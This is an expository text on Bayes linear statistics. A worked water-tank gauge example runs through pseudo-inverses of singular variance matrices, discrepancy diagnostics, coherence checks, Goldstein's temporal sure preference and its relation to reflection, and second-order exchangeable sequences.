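Suppose the person is still certain that the two records are identical, but states that their covariances with the level are 4 and 3. The equations for the weights then require 5b₁ + 5b₂ to equal both 4 and 3, so no weights satisfy them. Pseudo-inverses still produce estimates, but different ones. With readings of 13 and 13, Moore-Penrose gives weights of 0.35 and 0.35 and an estimate of 12.1, while relying on the first record gives 12.4 and relying on the second gives 11.8. The supposed adjusted variances are 1.55, 0.8 and 2.2, respectively.

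The data have done nothing wrong here. The trouble is in the beliefs, because

var[X − 3(D₁ − D₂)] = 4 − 6 × (4 − 3) + 0 = −2

At these prices, an opponent could win at least £2 from the person for certain.

A mistake like this is easy to make in software. In [B/D], every covariance is zero until the user specifies it, according to Wooff's 1998 page *Overview*. If the user enters 4 for the first record's covariance and forgets the second, which stays at 0, the Moore-Penrose estimate from two readings of 13 drops to 11.2. The three adjusted variances above were all positive and looked reasonable, so a glance at the output would not reveal the mistake.

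### When the data contradict a certainty

With the original covariances of 4 and 4, the beliefs are coherent, but readings of 13 and 15 contradict them. The person would have given away a ticket that pays (D₁ − D₂)² pounds, and would now owe £4 on it. Conditioning on these readings gives no answer, because their probability was zero and Bayes' theorem would divide zero by zero. The linear formula still returns an estimate, which depends on an assumption about what went wrong.

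To find the assumption behind the Moore-Penrose weights, suppose that each record has its own small copying error, with variance ε and no covariance with anything else. The diagonal entries of var[D] become 5 + ε. The matrix now has an inverse, and each weight is

4/(10 + ε)

As ε shrinks to zero, both weights approach 0.4. Using the Moore-Penrose inverse therefore amounts to assuming the two records are equally likely to be off and taking their average, 14, as the reading. The estimate is 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 13.2.

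If only the second record contains an error, the equations for the weights are

5b₁ + 5b₂ = 4

5b₁ + (5 + ε)b₂ = 4

Subtracting one equation from the other gives εb₂ = 0, so the second weight is zero and the first is 0.8, whatever the size of the error. This would be the better assumption if the first record were the original logbook entry and the second a hurried copy. If instead both records had very small error variances, with the copy's three times the logbook's, the weights would approach 0.6 and 0.2, and the estimate would be 12.8.

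The notes from LTCC give a general recipe of this kind for least-squares problems, which is to add just enough "pseudo-data" to supply the missing directions and then invert the result. Adding ε to the second record's variance is an example, and it produces an exact pseudo-inverse for any positive ε. Adding ε to both variances produces one only in the limit as ε goes to zero, because it also adds variation in the direction that already had some.

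The Moore-Penrose assumption also depends on the units. If the spreadsheet held the second record in millimetres, its variance would be 500, its covariance with the first record 50, and its covariance with the level 40. Readings of 13 centimetres and 130 millimetres would still give 12.4, but readings of 13 centimetres and 150 millimetres would give 13.98 instead of 13.2. Assuming equal errors in the recorded numbers now means assuming that a one-centimetre error in the first record is as likely as a one-millimetre error in the second, so nearly all the weight goes to the second.

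[B/D] can convert a matrix to correlations before inverting it, according to Durham University. If the user then converts back, the result is still a pseudo-inverse of the original matrix, but it no longer depends on the units. The estimate returns to 13.2. This amounts to assuming errors proportional to each quantity's standard deviation, which is more sensible than letting their relative sizes depend on the units, but the person may not have considered that assumption.

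The person should find out why the records differ before using either estimate. A two-centimetre gap between numbers that were supposed to be identical suggests a typing mistake or a mix-up between two days, and the limit of very small errors doesn't model either kind of mistake.

### The discrepancy

Data can also be surprising without contradicting anything. The usual measure for this is the discrepancy,

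(d − E[D])ᵀ G (d − E[D])

which statisticians know as a squared Mahalanobis distance. For one reading, it is the squared surprise divided by the variance, so the original reading of 13 has a discrepancy of 9/5 = 1.8. With several readings, the formula also allows for their covariances.

Before the data arrive, the expected discrepancy is the rank of var[D]. The eigenvectors of var[D] split the surprise into uncorrelated parts. V† divides the square of each part with positive variance by that variance, and parts with variance zero contribute nothing. Each part with positive variance therefore has an expected contribution of 1, and the number of these parts is the rank. (For any other pseudo-inverse G, the expected discrepancy is the sum of the diagonal entries of GV, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. These are all 0 or 1 because GVGV = GV, and their sum is again the rank.) Wooff divides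 the discrepancy by the rank to get a discrepancy ratio, which should be around 1.

The measure is most useful when each reading looks normal alone. The readings of the two separate gauges, for example, each have variance 5, and their covariance is 4. Readings of 13 and 12 have a discrepancy of 17/9, or about 1.9, close to the expected 2. Readings of 13 and 7 are each three centimetres from their mean, with a separate discrepancy of 1.8, but their joint discrepancy is 18. Both gauges measure the same water, so the person did not expect their readings to deviate in opposite directions. The conflict does not show in the estimate of the level, which stays at 10 because the two deviations cancel. Wooff warns that large but contradictory changes can leave the final beliefs almost where they started.

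With a singular matrix, the discrepancy can miss the worst conflicts. For the duplicated readings, the Moore-Penrose formula is

(1/20) × (3 + 5)² = 3.2

when the records are 13 and 15. The expected value is 1, so 3.2 is on the high side. But records of 14 and 14 also give 3.2, and they contradict nothing. The formula uses only the sum of the surprises and ignores the difference between the records. Records of 0 and 20 would have a discrepancy of exactly zero, the least surprising result possible, even though the person was certain the two numbers would be equal.

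The cause is the treatment of the zero eigenvalue. If the records had small independent errors of variance ε, a difference of 2 would add

2²/(2ε) = 2/ε

to the discrepancy, which grows without limit as ε shrinks. Moore-Penrose replaces the reciprocal of zero by zero, so a contribution that should be infinite disappears. The person therefore has to check the combinations with variance zero separately.

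For several unknowns, Wooff's measure is a matrix version of the earlier ratio of the squared change in the mean to the resolved variance. The resolved variance matrix is often singular. For example, with two tanks and a gauge on only one, the two means can change only in a fixed proportion. If the levels have covariance 2, a reading of 13 raises the first mean by 2.4 and the second by 1.2. The updating equation always changes the means in this proportion, provided the beliefs and data have passed their own checks. The measure is 1.8 with any pseudo-inverse, compared with an expected value of 1.

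### Checking the beliefs and the data

Goldstein and Wooff's 2007 textbook requires checking that the stated variances and covariances are coherent and that the data are possible under them. To check coherence, the person can test whether all the eigenvalues of the joint variance matrix of X and D are zero or more. They can also check it in three steps, which show where any fault lies.

First, var[D] must have no negative eigenvalues. This can fail when people fill in correlations pair by pair or estimate them from different sets of records. Finding an inverse doesn't rule this out, because an incoherent variance matrix can still have one. The earlier trio with variances of 1 and correlations of −0.9 is an example, since its eigenvalues are 1.9, 1.9 and −0.8, none of them zero.

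Next, the covariances with the unknowns must lie in the range of var[D]. With any pseudo-inverse G, the test is

var[D] G cov[D,X] = cov[D,X]

With covariances of 4 and 3, the Moore-Penrose pseudo-inverse gives 3.5 and 3.5 on the left side, so the test fails. The test is unnecessary if var[D] has an ordinary inverse.

Finally, the adjusted variance must not be negative. For several unknowns, the adjusted variance matrix must be non-negative definite. If the person specified a covariance of 4.6 between the level and a single gauge reading, the adjusted variance would be 4 − 4.6²/5 = −0.23, because that covariance implies a correlation of 1.03, which is above the maximum of 1.

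If the beliefs pass all three tests, every combination of X and D has a variance of zero or more, because it splits into a part that depends on D and an uncorrelated remainder. Beliefs about bounded quantities and events must also satisfy the stricter limits from the fundamental theorem of prevision.

The test for the data has the same form as the test for the covariances:

var[D] G (d − E[D]) = d − E[D]

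For records of 13 and 15, the surprises are 3 and 5, and the left side is 4 and 4 with the Moore-Penrose pseudo-inverse. Subtracting the left side from the surprises leaves −1 and 1, which shows that the records contradict each other. For a total and its parts, the same test shows whether the recorded parts sum to the recorded total.

Wooff explains that [B/D] accepts belief specifications without checking their coherence, and generally leaves that check until an adjustment uses them. Users can test coherence themselves with one command or inspect the eigenvalues with another. For repeated observations, Durham University's instructions require the prior variances to be coherent together with any observations over the data.

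### Matrices that are nearly singular

On a computer, a singular variance matrix can be hard to tell from a non-singular one. MathWorks, which makes the numerical software MATLAB, warns that rounding can turn a zero eigenvalue into a tiny positive or negative number. A pseudo-inverse treats the reciprocal of 0 as 0, but if rounding has turned that 0 into 10⁻¹⁶, the reciprocal is 10¹⁶. Multiplying by this number can turn rounding errors in the sixteenth digit of a covariance into weights of ordinary size.

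Software deals with this by treating an eigenvalue or a similar quantity as zero when it falls below a set tolerance. In a routine from the numerical software supplier NAG, the default tolerance is the smaller of 10⁻⁵ and the square root of the machine's precision, which is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ in standard double-precision arithmetic. Lowering the tolerance makes the routine more likely to treat the variables as having full rank.

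A tolerance of that size guards against the computer's rounding errors, but people's judgements are far less precise. Suppose the person enters a covariance of 4.999 between the two records, and covariances of 4 and 3.99 with the level. The eigenvalues of var[D] are 9.999 and 0.001, and the beliefs are coherent, but the weights are 5.40 and −4.60. Readings of 13 and 13 still give an estimate of 12.4, but readings of 13 and 13.1 give 11.9. The difference between the records has variance 0.002 and covariance 0.01 with the level, so these beliefs imply that each centimetre of difference shifts the estimate of the level by 0.01/0.002 = 5 centimetres, which nobody would say if asked.

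The person could raise the tolerance until the program treats 0.001 as zero. Both weights would then be close to 0.4, and readings of 13 and 13.1 would give 12.4. But this again assumes that the records are certain to be identical, which those two readings contradict.

The other common remedy is to add a small variance to each diagonal entry. Adding 0.05 changes the weights to 0.50 and 0.30, and the estimate from 13 and 13.1 is again 12.4. With the added variance, readings of 13 and 15 have a discrepancy of 42, against an expected 2, so the ordinary diagnostic now detects the conflict. But the person has now stated that each record contains an independent error with a standard deviation of about 0.22 centimetres. If they think copying errors are about that large, the extra variance belongs in their beliefs from the start. If they added it only to make the program run, the adjusted variance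 of 0.82 includes an error they do not believe exists.

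## Present beliefs about future beliefs: the argument from temporal coherence, 1983 to 2006

The coherence checks so far apply to the beliefs a person holds at one time. Suppose someone gives the tank's level a mean of 10 on Monday, sees the gauge read 13, and gives the level a mean of 6 on Tuesday. Each day's prices can be coherent, so an opponent who trades on only one day can't be sure of winning anything. The philosopher Brian Skyrms points out that the classical sure-loss arguments do not show how to move from one coherent set of probabilities to another when new evidence arrives.

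Goldstein approached this problem in a three-page paper, *The Prevision of a Prevision* (1983). A person does not yet know what mean they will have for the level tomorrow, so that mean is a random quantity, and they can have beliefs about it today. Huttegger (2017), in *Reflection*, quotes a passage in which Goldstein grants that he may be unable to describe how or why his beliefs will change. Goldstein maintains that coherence still guides what he should now believe about the change.

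### What the sure-loss argument for conditioning proves

De Finetti's conditional previsions are the prices a person sets today for bets that are called off if a given event does not happen. In *Does Bayes Theorem Work?*, Goldstein sees no obvious relationship between these prices and the ones the person will set after learning that the event has happened.

A well-known argument seems to supply one. Suppose a caretaker gives a probability of 0.5 to a tank's gauge reading above 10. She would pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if the tank overflows this week, provided she gets a refund if the gauge does not read above 10. But she has also announced that if the gauge does read above 10, she will then price the ticket at 40p.

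An opponent sells her the overflow ticket for 60p on those terms. He also sells her, for 10p, a ticket that pays 20p if the gauge reads above 10. If it does, he buys the overflow ticket back for 40p, so she loses 20p on that ticket and makes 10p on the other. If it does not, he refunds the 60p and keeps the 10p, so she loses 10p in either case.

The scheme depends on the announcement. If her later price might be either 40p or 70p, these trades no longer guarantee him a profit.

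According to Goldstein, nobody can prove more than results of this kind, which concern a person who has stated both a joint distribution and a rule for turning observed values into new probabilities. If the rule differs from conditional probability, an opponent can guarantee that person a loss. This eliminates the alternatives to conditioning among rules that use only present beliefs and the data, but it does not show that anyone must have such a rule. Fuchs and Schack (2011) likewise conclude that coherence does not force a person to update by conditioning. Deriving conditioning from coherence over time requires a specialised extra assumption.

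### Why learning rarely follows a rule fixed in advance

People usually find out more than they planned to. By the time the person reads the gauge, they may have noticed a wet patch on the floor or heard that it rained all night. If they noticed nothing unusual, that is information too. Goldstein considers it self-contradictory to say that a conditional probability is what someone should believe if they observe the event "and nothing else", because the fact that they observed nothing else was not part of the event, and adding it would change the condition. Jeffrey had a related objection to the advice to condition on one's total new evidence: he thought we often can't formulate a sentence that expresses it.

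A statistician may also read more of the literature, work out some mathematics or plot the data in a new way, and any of these can change what they conclude from the same observations. They may even discard the statistical model, and with it the parameters in their conditional probabilities. Goldstein writes that he cannot remember a non-trivial Bayesian analysis that followed the official procedure.

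His paper appeared in *Bayesian Analysis* with comments from other statisticians. In one of these, *Does it Make Sense to be an “Objective Bayesian”?*, Fienberg (2006) defends the subjective theory but likewise concedes that revising a model or a prior means stepping outside that theory.

Troffaes and Goldstein (2013), in *A Note on the Temporal Sure Preference Principle*, point out that in practice people revise their beliefs and then act on the revised ones. Someone who wants to know how they will act therefore needs beliefs about their later beliefs. A person could avoid this need by making every future decision today, so that only their present beliefs mattered, and Troffaes and Goldstein accept that this is consistent.

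### Temporal sure preference

A person's present beliefs can't determine their later ones, because the person may know more by then. For the same reason, it makes sense for later beliefs to guide present ones, as far as the person can predict them.

Goldstein applies this to preferences between small random penalties. A person has a sure preference for penalty J over penalty K at a future time t if they know now, as a matter of logic, that they will not strictly prefer K at that time. Temporal sure preference is the principle that a person with such a preference should not strictly prefer K now. Troffaes and Goldstein justify a version of this principle by arguing that if someone is sure to accept a deal at time t, they may as well accept it now, because the payoff is the same.

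It might seem that nobody has sure preferences, since they do not know what they will believe. But the squared penalty provides one for every quantity. Write E_t[X] for the mean that the person will have for X at time t, and let F be any number that they are certain to know by then, such as the gauge reading or something they can calculate from it. At time t, both F and E_t[X] will be known numbers, so

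E_t[(X − F)²] − E_t[(X − E_t[X])²] = (E_t[X] − F)²

The right side is a square, so it can't be negative. Whatever the person comes to believe, they will not prefer the penalty (X − F)² to the penalty (X − E_t[X])². By temporal sure preference, they should not prefer it now:

E[(X − E_t[X])²] ≤ E[(X − F)²]

Both sides of the inequality are expectations the person has today. The person must expect their later mean to come at least as close to X as any other estimate they could produce by then. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms describes a parallel theorem in decision theory, that an informed decision never has lower expected utility than an uninformed one. That theorem assumes the person will learn by conditioning, whereas Goldstein's inequality assumes nothing about how they will learn.

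The proof applies the principle only once, to the difference between two penalties. Troffaes and Goldstein stress this because an argument that took the possible later states one at a time would need a further assumption to combine infinitely many of them. The person also does not have to list those states, which would be nearly impossible because they would include every opinion the person might come to have. Their later paper, *Foundations for Temporal Reasoning Using Lower Previsions Without a Possibility Space*, derives the same results without any such list, as part of a theory that also covers lower previsions.

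### The two residuals

Let S = X − E_t[X] be the error of the later mean. Take any quantity Z that the person is certain to know by time t, and any constant c. Putting F = E_t[X] + cZ into the inequality gives

E[S²] ≤ E[S²] − 2cE[SZ] + c²E[Z²]

If E[SZ] were positive, a small positive c would make the right side smaller than the left. If it were negative, a small negative c would do the same. Therefore

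E[SZ] = 0

for every such Z, provided that the person has stated the expectations involved.

With Z = 1, this gives E[S] = 0, and so

E[E_t[X]] = E[X]

Someone whose mean for the level is 10 today must expect tomorrow's mean to be 10. They can be confident that it will change, but they can't expect it to rise or fall on average. If they did, they would already have a reason to change today's mean.

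Taking Z = D and then Z = E_t[X] in the result shows that S is uncorrelated with both the data and the later mean. This applies only if the person is certain to have seen the data by time t.

Now let R = E_t[X] − E_D[X] be the gap between the later mean and the adjusted expectation. The error of the adjusted expectation, X − E_D[X], equals R + S. It has mean zero and is uncorrelated with D, because that is what makes the adjusted expectation the best linear estimate. S has mean zero and is uncorrelated with D as well, so the same must be true of R. And since R consists of the later mean minus a linear function of the data, it is uncorrelated with S. Goldstein's two equations are therefore

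X = E_t[X] + S

E_t[X] = E_D[X] + R

where R and S have mean zero and are uncorrelated with each other and with D, and S is also uncorrelated with E_t[X].

The equations have the same form. The later mean is an estimate of the level with error S, and the adjusted expectation is an estimate of the later mean with error R. The adjusted expectation is also the best linear estimate of the later mean, so a person predicting that mean with a formula a + bD would choose the same a and b as for predicting the level itself.

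### What the gauge implies about tomorrow's variance

For the tank, the two equations combine into

X = 10 + 0.8(D − 10) + R + S

The three random parts on the right are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of X:

4 = 3.2 + var[R] + var[S]

The variances of R and S therefore sum to 0.8. The variance of S has a simple meaning. Today's expectation of S² equals today's expectation of tomorrow's expectation of S², and tomorrow's expectation of S² is the variance that the person will then have for the level. So

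E[var_t[X]] = var[S] ≤ 0.8

The person must expect their later variance to be at most 0.8, although they haven't said how they will use the reading or what else they might learn. How the 0.8 divides between R and S depends on what happens in the meantime:

| What the person will do | Variance of R | Variance of S |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The woman with normal distributions conditions on the reading | 0 | 0.8 |
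| Someone also sees a second gauge and adjusts by both | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| The man with the valve conditions on the reading | 0.8 | 0 |

The bound applies to the average later variance over everything that could happen, so the variance can exceed 0.8 on a particular day. For example, if the person hears that someone has dropped the gauge, they may be almost as unsure of the level as before. But since the later variance is never negative and its mean is at most 0.8, the person must think there is at most a 20% chance (0.8/4) that it will be 4, their starting variance, or more.

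The bound also requires them to be certain that they will see the reading. If the gauge might break first, they are not sure they will know D by tomorrow, and the limit of 0.8 no longer follows.

Temporal sure preference rules out some plans. Ignoring the gauge would give S a variance of 4, and taking every reading at face value would give it a variance of 1, both of which exceed the limit of 0.8.

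An opponent can make money from this mistake. Suppose the person who plans to trust the gauge owes a penalty of (X − D)² pounds. Today they expect that penalty to cost them £1. They expect the penalty (X − 2 − 0.8D)² to cost 80p, so they would pay 20p to owe that instead. Once they have read the gauge and adopted D as their mean, they prefer the original penalty again and would pay 0.04(D − 10)² pounds to return to it. If the reading is 13, they pay 36p to switch back, so they have paid 56p in total to owe the same penalty as at the start. They would lose at least 20p whatever the reading.

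Anyone who fixes a linear rule in advance for their later mean must choose the adjusted expectation. Under any linear rule, R is a constant plus a weighted sum of the data. Since R must also have mean zero and be uncorrelated with the data, it must be zero. This is the counterpart of the sure-loss argument for conditioning and, like that argument, it applies only to people who have fixed a rule in advance.

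### Conditional probabilities as forecasts

Because conditioning on events is a special case of linear adjustment, Goldstein's second equation covers it too. For a single event, let H be 1 if it happens and 0 if not. The probability that the person will later give to another event A is

P_t(A) = P(A | H)H + P(A | not H)(1 − H) + R

Here R satisfies the stronger condition that it averages zero whether or not the event H happens. Because R has mean zero and is uncorrelated with H, E[RH] = 0. Dividing by the probability of H gives E[R | H] = 0, and similarly E[R | not H] = 0.

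J. Doe's probability of dying during the year was 0.083 given an age of at least 75. On Goldstein's account, someone who states this number today is committed only to expecting that, if Doe is at least 75, their later probability will be 0.083 on average. Their actual probability when they learn Doe's age may be different, because by then they may also have heard that Doe was in intensive care, which could raise it to 0.4, or had just finished a marathon, which could lower it to 0.01.

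Draper (2006), in *Coherence and calibration*, thought this equation "looks funny". It adds R to a probability, which seems to allow results below 0 or above 1, so he asked whether R needed further constraints. Goldstein (2006), in *Subjectivity and objectivity in Bayesian statistics*, agreed that it did. He explained that he had derived the relation for expectations in general, where quantities may have no limits, and that R is subject to whatever limits apply in a particular case.

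In the Doe example, the later probability must lie between 0 and 1, so if Doe is at least 75, R must lie between −0.083 and 0.917. A quantity between 0 and 1 with mean 0.083 has a variance of at most 0.083 × 0.917, or 0.076, so the variance of R cannot exceed 0.076 either. Draper was right that mean zero is not enough, but the missing constraints follow from the coherence of the later beliefs, which the derivation already assumes.

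More detailed conditioning reduces R. The variance of the later belief doesn't depend on how the person forecasts it, so a forecast that explains more of that variance leaves less in R. For the man with the valve, R is zero if he gives a conditional expectation for each of his four possible readings. Goldstein concludes that a full probabilistic specification is "a refinement of degree, not of kind", worth making if the better forecast justifies the effort.

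He also maintains that one can derive this relation only by starting from expectation, which seems too strong. The relation does involve the expectation of a future probability, but one can define that expectation from a distribution in the usual way. *Generalized Learning and Conditional Expectation* (2022) gives arguments for similar principles within ordinary measure theory. The advantage of starting from expectation is practical, since the person does not need a probability distribution over their own future opinions.

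### Whether to adopt the forecast

In his slides, Goldstein says that Bayesian analysis does not tell people how to update their beliefs. Thinking that it does is an example of what he calls the modeller's fallacy, which is treating the analysis of a model as an analysis of the system itself. Users of a climate model, for example, must allow for the error in its forecast. Similarly, he treats the adjusted expectation as a model of a later belief, with R as its error. He sees no more reason to expect a rule for getting from prior to posterior beliefs than to expect one for forming prior beliefs.

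If the gauge reads 13, the forecast made before the reading gives 12.4. A person who then notices that the needle sticks can settle on 11.5 instead without violating any principle, because temporal sure preference constrained only what they expected beforehand.

The forecast is also weaker for an ordinary reading than for an event, because R can depend on D without being correlated with it. After readings of 7, 9, 11 and 13, the man with the valve has an R of 0.4, −1.2, 1.2 and −0.4. These values average zero and have no straight-line trend. But he knows in advance that if the gauge reads 13, he will end up 0.4 below the forecast. The two equations still hold for him, as they do for anyone who accepts temporal sure preference, including people who condition fully. They therefore do not show that the linear rule is better than conditioning.

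They do give a reason to adopt 12.4 to a person who has stated only means, variances and covariances, and has since learned only the reading and had no further thoughts. No other linear rule would have been consistent with the person's earlier beliefs, and nothing they have stated favours a particular nonlinear rule. This makes 12.4 a sensible default, but does not show that it is the only rational belief.

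Temporal coherence also does not make beliefs accurate. A person can expect tomorrow's mean to equal today's, as they should, and be badly wrong on both days. In the 2006 discussion, Draper mainly argued that an analysis needs to predict well and not only be coherent, and his example shows how much depends on judgement.

In 1992 a Scottish trial of a clot-dissolving drug with 311 heart-attack patients found that it reduced deaths by 49%. Two statisticians, Pocock and Spiegelhalter, combined this result with what researchers already knew about similar drugs, and predicted that later studies would find a reduction of about 27%. A review of the evidence in 2000 estimated it at about 17%. Goldstein replied that the prediction improved on the trial's estimate because Pocock and Spiegelhalter had judged well how past and future trials were related. That seems right, but they could have judged this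 badly and still satisfied temporal sure preference.

### Foreseen forgetting and changes of character

Some later beliefs do not deserve deference. Suppose the person has read the gauge and now has a mean of 12.4, but knows that in a year they will have forgotten the reading and returned to a mean of 10. They are sure they will then prefer the penalty (X − 10)² to the penalty (X − 12.4)². Temporal sure preference would require them not to prefer the second penalty now, so they would have to disregard the reading because they will later forget it.

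Troffaes and Goldstein accept this objection and add the case of someone who foresees a change of personality, like Dr Jekyll's, that would make their future judgements suspect. They therefore regard the principle as a weak assumption that suits many problems, not as a fundamental condition of rationality. The person must decide whether it suits the problem at hand.

The restriction matters little in the work Bayes linear methods are meant for. A scientist who keeps records and expects to know more next month can reasonably accept the principle for that month. Williamson and Goldstein (2015), for example, rely on it when they combine several full Bayesian analyses of one problem. But the restriction does mean that the two equations depend on a judgement about one's future self as well as on the stated means, variances and covariances.

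### Van Fraassen's reflection principle

In 1984, a year after Goldstein's first paper on the subject, van Fraassen proposed a principle that he called reflection:

P(A | P_t(A) = p) = p

Under van Fraassen's reflection principle, if you suppose that tomorrow you will give rain a probability of 0.7, then on that supposition you should give it 0.7 now. Spohn (2023) notes that he considered the idea in 1978 and Goldstein in 1983, both before van Fraassen. According to Fuchs and Schack, reflection entails Goldstein's constraint that your current expectation of a quantity should equal your current expectation of tomorrow's expectation of it.

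Temporal sure preference leads to reflection as well, if the person has stated enough. Let X be 1 if A happens and 0 if not, and let Z be 1 if P_t(A) turns out to be p and 0 otherwise. The person will know Z by time t, so E[SZ] = 0. Written out, this is

E[XZ] = pE[Z]

If E[Z] is not zero, dividing by it gives van Fraassen's equation. Someone who has stated only means, variances and covariances cannot take this step, because they have given no expectations involving Z. They get the linear version, in which adjusting X by E_t[X] gives E_t[X] itself.

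Because the two principles are so close, objections to reflection also count against Goldstein's argument. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, attributes reflection to both men and denies that rationality requires it. In his example, a person thinks that after ten drinks they may become sure they can drive safely. Reflection would require them to believe now that, if they did become sure, they would be right.

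Goldstein and van Fraassen both supported reflection with a sure-loss argument in which the bets are made at different times, and Maher calls that argument fallacious. The drinker example shows the flaw. An opponent could make a sure profit by trading with the drinker before and after the drinks. But the drinker can prevent this by leaving their wallet at home, and the loss would not be evidence that their sober opinion was mistaken.

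The philosopher David Christensen raised a further problem, which Easwaran and Stern discuss in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*. If two neighbours price the same ticket differently, an opponent can buy from one and sell to the other, and the pair are certain to lose money. Nobody concludes that neighbours must share their opinions. Likewise, a sure loss shared between a person today and the same person tomorrow does not by itself show that either is irrational. Easwaran and Stern agree that there is no general pressure to be coherent over time but argue that there is in particular cases, which is close to the position of Troffaes and Goldstein.

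These criticisms do not favour conditioning over the Bayes linear approach. Briggs observes in *Distorted Reflection* that the usual defence of conditioning is also a sure-loss argument with bets at different times. If the counterexamples to reflection discredit such arguments, they weaken the case for conditioning too.

Huttegger responds to the counterexamples by restricting reflection to changes of belief that come from learning. This excludes cases like the drinker's, where something other than new information changes the person's mind. The restriction works well for drink and forgetting, which are easy to recognise, but it helps less with a gradual change of outlook, where it may be unclear whether the change came from learning. If "learning" meant whatever satisfies the principle, the restricted version would be true by definition.

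*Superconditioning* (Huttegger, 2024) extends a result of Diaconis and Zabell about when one can represent a change of belief as conditioning in a larger model. One can do so if and only if the prior and the set of possible posteriors satisfy a general form of reflection. A Bayesian could therefore reply that Goldstein's learners do condition, in a model with events for the wet patch, the sticking needle and every second thought. But building that model requires a prior and a list of the possible posteriors, whereas the person with the tank has given a mean, a variance and a covariance, and can't say in advance what they might come to think.

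## Learning from repeated observations, 1986 onward

The tank example has so far assumed a model in which each gauge reading equals the true level plus an unrelated error. People see only the readings, never the levels and errors separately, so one could ask where this model came from. De Finetti wanted statistical models to follow from judgements about things people can observe. He achieved this for yes-or-no events in the 1930s, and Goldstein did the same for means, variances and covariances in *Exchangeable Belief Structures* (1986).

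### From symmetry to a model

De Finetti started from a judgement of symmetry. Someone about to toss a bent coin many times may think the order of the results doesn't matter, so that two heads and a tail are equally probable in any order. Such events are called exchangeable. By de Finetti's representation theorem, if the person would extend this judgement to an unlimited number of tosses, their probabilities match those of someone who thinks the coin has an unknown chance of heads, assigns that chance a probability distribution, and treats the tosses as independent given the chance. The unknown chance is the long-run proportion of heads.

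This theorem requires a probability for every finite sequence of results, whereas Goldstein's version requires only three numbers. A sequence D₁, D₂, … is second-order exchangeable if the person gives every member the same mean μ and variance σ², and every pair the same covariance γ. Goldstein proved that if the sequence is unlimited, then

Dᵢ = M + Rᵢ

The common part M has mean μ and variance γ. Each residual Rᵢ has mean 0 and variance σ² − γ, and is uncorrelated with M and with the other residuals.

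Suppose someone plans to put many gauges of the same kind on one tank. They give each reading mean 10 and variance 5, and each pair of readings covariance 4, without mentioning levels or errors. The theorem then gives an M with variance 4 and residuals with variance 1, the same numbers as in the model of a level plus an error. Because of the symmetry, they also need to specify only three numbers for 100 readings, instead of 5,150 means, variances and covariances.

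Goldstein requires only that the residuals be uncorrelated. Randell, Goldstein and Jonathan point out in *Bayes linear variance structure learning for inspection of large scale physical systems* (2013) that this is a weaker judgement than the independence usually assumed in classical statistics.

### M as a limit of averages

The proof constructs M from the readings. Let D̄ₙ be the average of the first n readings. If m is smaller than n, then

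var[D̄ₘ − D̄ₙ] = (σ² − γ)(1/m − 1/n)

For the gauges, the difference between the average of the first 100 readings and the average of the first 1,000 has variance 0.009. This variance goes to zero as both numbers grow, so in the geometry of the belief structure the averages close in on a single point. Goldstein takes that point as M. (Strictly, the belief structure must first include the limits of all such sequences.)

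The covariance of D̄ₙ with any one of its readings is γ + (σ² − γ)/n, and so is its variance. Both tend to γ, so M has variance γ and has covariance γ with every reading. If Rᵢ is defined as Dᵢ − M, then

cov[M,Rᵢ] = γ − γ = 0

cov[Rᵢ,Rⱼ] = γ − γ − γ + γ = 0

as the theorem claims. Wilkinson extends the same argument to sequences in which only neighbouring members have a special relation, such as successive differences in a series of sales figures.

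M is therefore the long-run average reading. Measuring it would take infinitely many gauges, so nobody could settle a bet on it, and it isn't a quantity by Lad's standard, which requires a measurement that someone could carry out. But a statement about M is approximately a statement about the average of a great many readings, which someone could measure.

### Why a finite sequence needs care

Suppose exactly one of four gauges is faulty, but the person has no idea which. Let Dᵢ be 1 if gauge i is faulty and 0 if not. Each Dᵢ has mean 1/4 and variance 3/16. Two gauges can't both be faulty, so each pair has covariance 0 − (1/4)² = −1/16. These beliefs are coherent and treat all four gauges alike, but no M exists, because its variance would have to be −1/16.

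The sum of n quantities has variance nσ² + n(n − 1)γ, which can't be negative, so γ must be at least −σ²/(n − 1). The four gauges are exactly at this limit. As n grows, the limit rises towards zero, so an infinite sequence can't have a negative covariance.

For a finite batch of N gauges, their average can replace M. The residuals then have covariance −(σ² − γ)/N, which is only −0.001 for 1,000 gauges of the earlier kind. If γ is zero or more, the person can instead treat the batch as the start of an unlimited sequence, because the same three numbers are coherent for a sequence of any length.

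### Updating from n readings

Since the person treats all the readings alike, they all get the same weight b in the estimate of M. The least-squares equations reduce to

σ²b + (n − 1)γb = γ

Solving for b gives

E_D[M] = μ + nγ/(nγ + σ² − γ) × (D̄ − μ)

var_D[M] = γ(σ² − γ)/(nγ + σ² − γ)

where D̄ is the average of the n readings. Four readings that average 13 give an estimate of 10 + (16/17) × 3 = 12.82 and a variance of 4/17 = 0.235.

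This is the actuaries' credibility formula again, with N = (σ² − γ)/γ. To use it, an insurer only has to judge that a customer's yearly claims are second-order exchangeable. The insurer doesn't have to believe that the customer has a "true" average claim.

The estimate depends on the readings only through their average. The deviation of any reading from the average, Dᵢ − D̄, has covariance γ − γ = 0 with M, and it is also uncorrelated with D̄ itself. So once the person has adjusted by the average, the deviations have nothing to add. The same holds for predicting a later reading, which has the same estimate as M but a larger variance, because it includes a residual of its own:

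| Readings averaging 13 | Estimate of M | Variance of M | Variance of the next reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12.40 | 0.800 | 1.800 |
| 4 | 12.82 | 0.235 | 1.235 |
| 20 | 12.96 | 0.049 | 1.049 |
| 100 | 12.99 | 0.010 | 1.010 |

With enough readings the person can learn M as precisely as they like, but the last column never falls below 1.

### When M is not what the person wants to know

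M equals the water level X only if the gauges have no error in common. If they share the calibration error considered earlier, which has variance 0.5, M is the level plus that error. Each pair of readings then has covariance 4.5, but each reading still has covariance 4 with X.

A quantity outside the sequence that has the same covariance with every member is co-exchangeable with the sequence. It depends on the readings only through M:

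X = E[X] + (cov[X,Dᵢ]/γ)(M − μ) + U

where U is uncorrelated with M and with all the residuals. Here U has variance 4 − 4²/4.5 = 0.44. A thousand more gauges from the same batch would not reduce the person's variance for the level below that.

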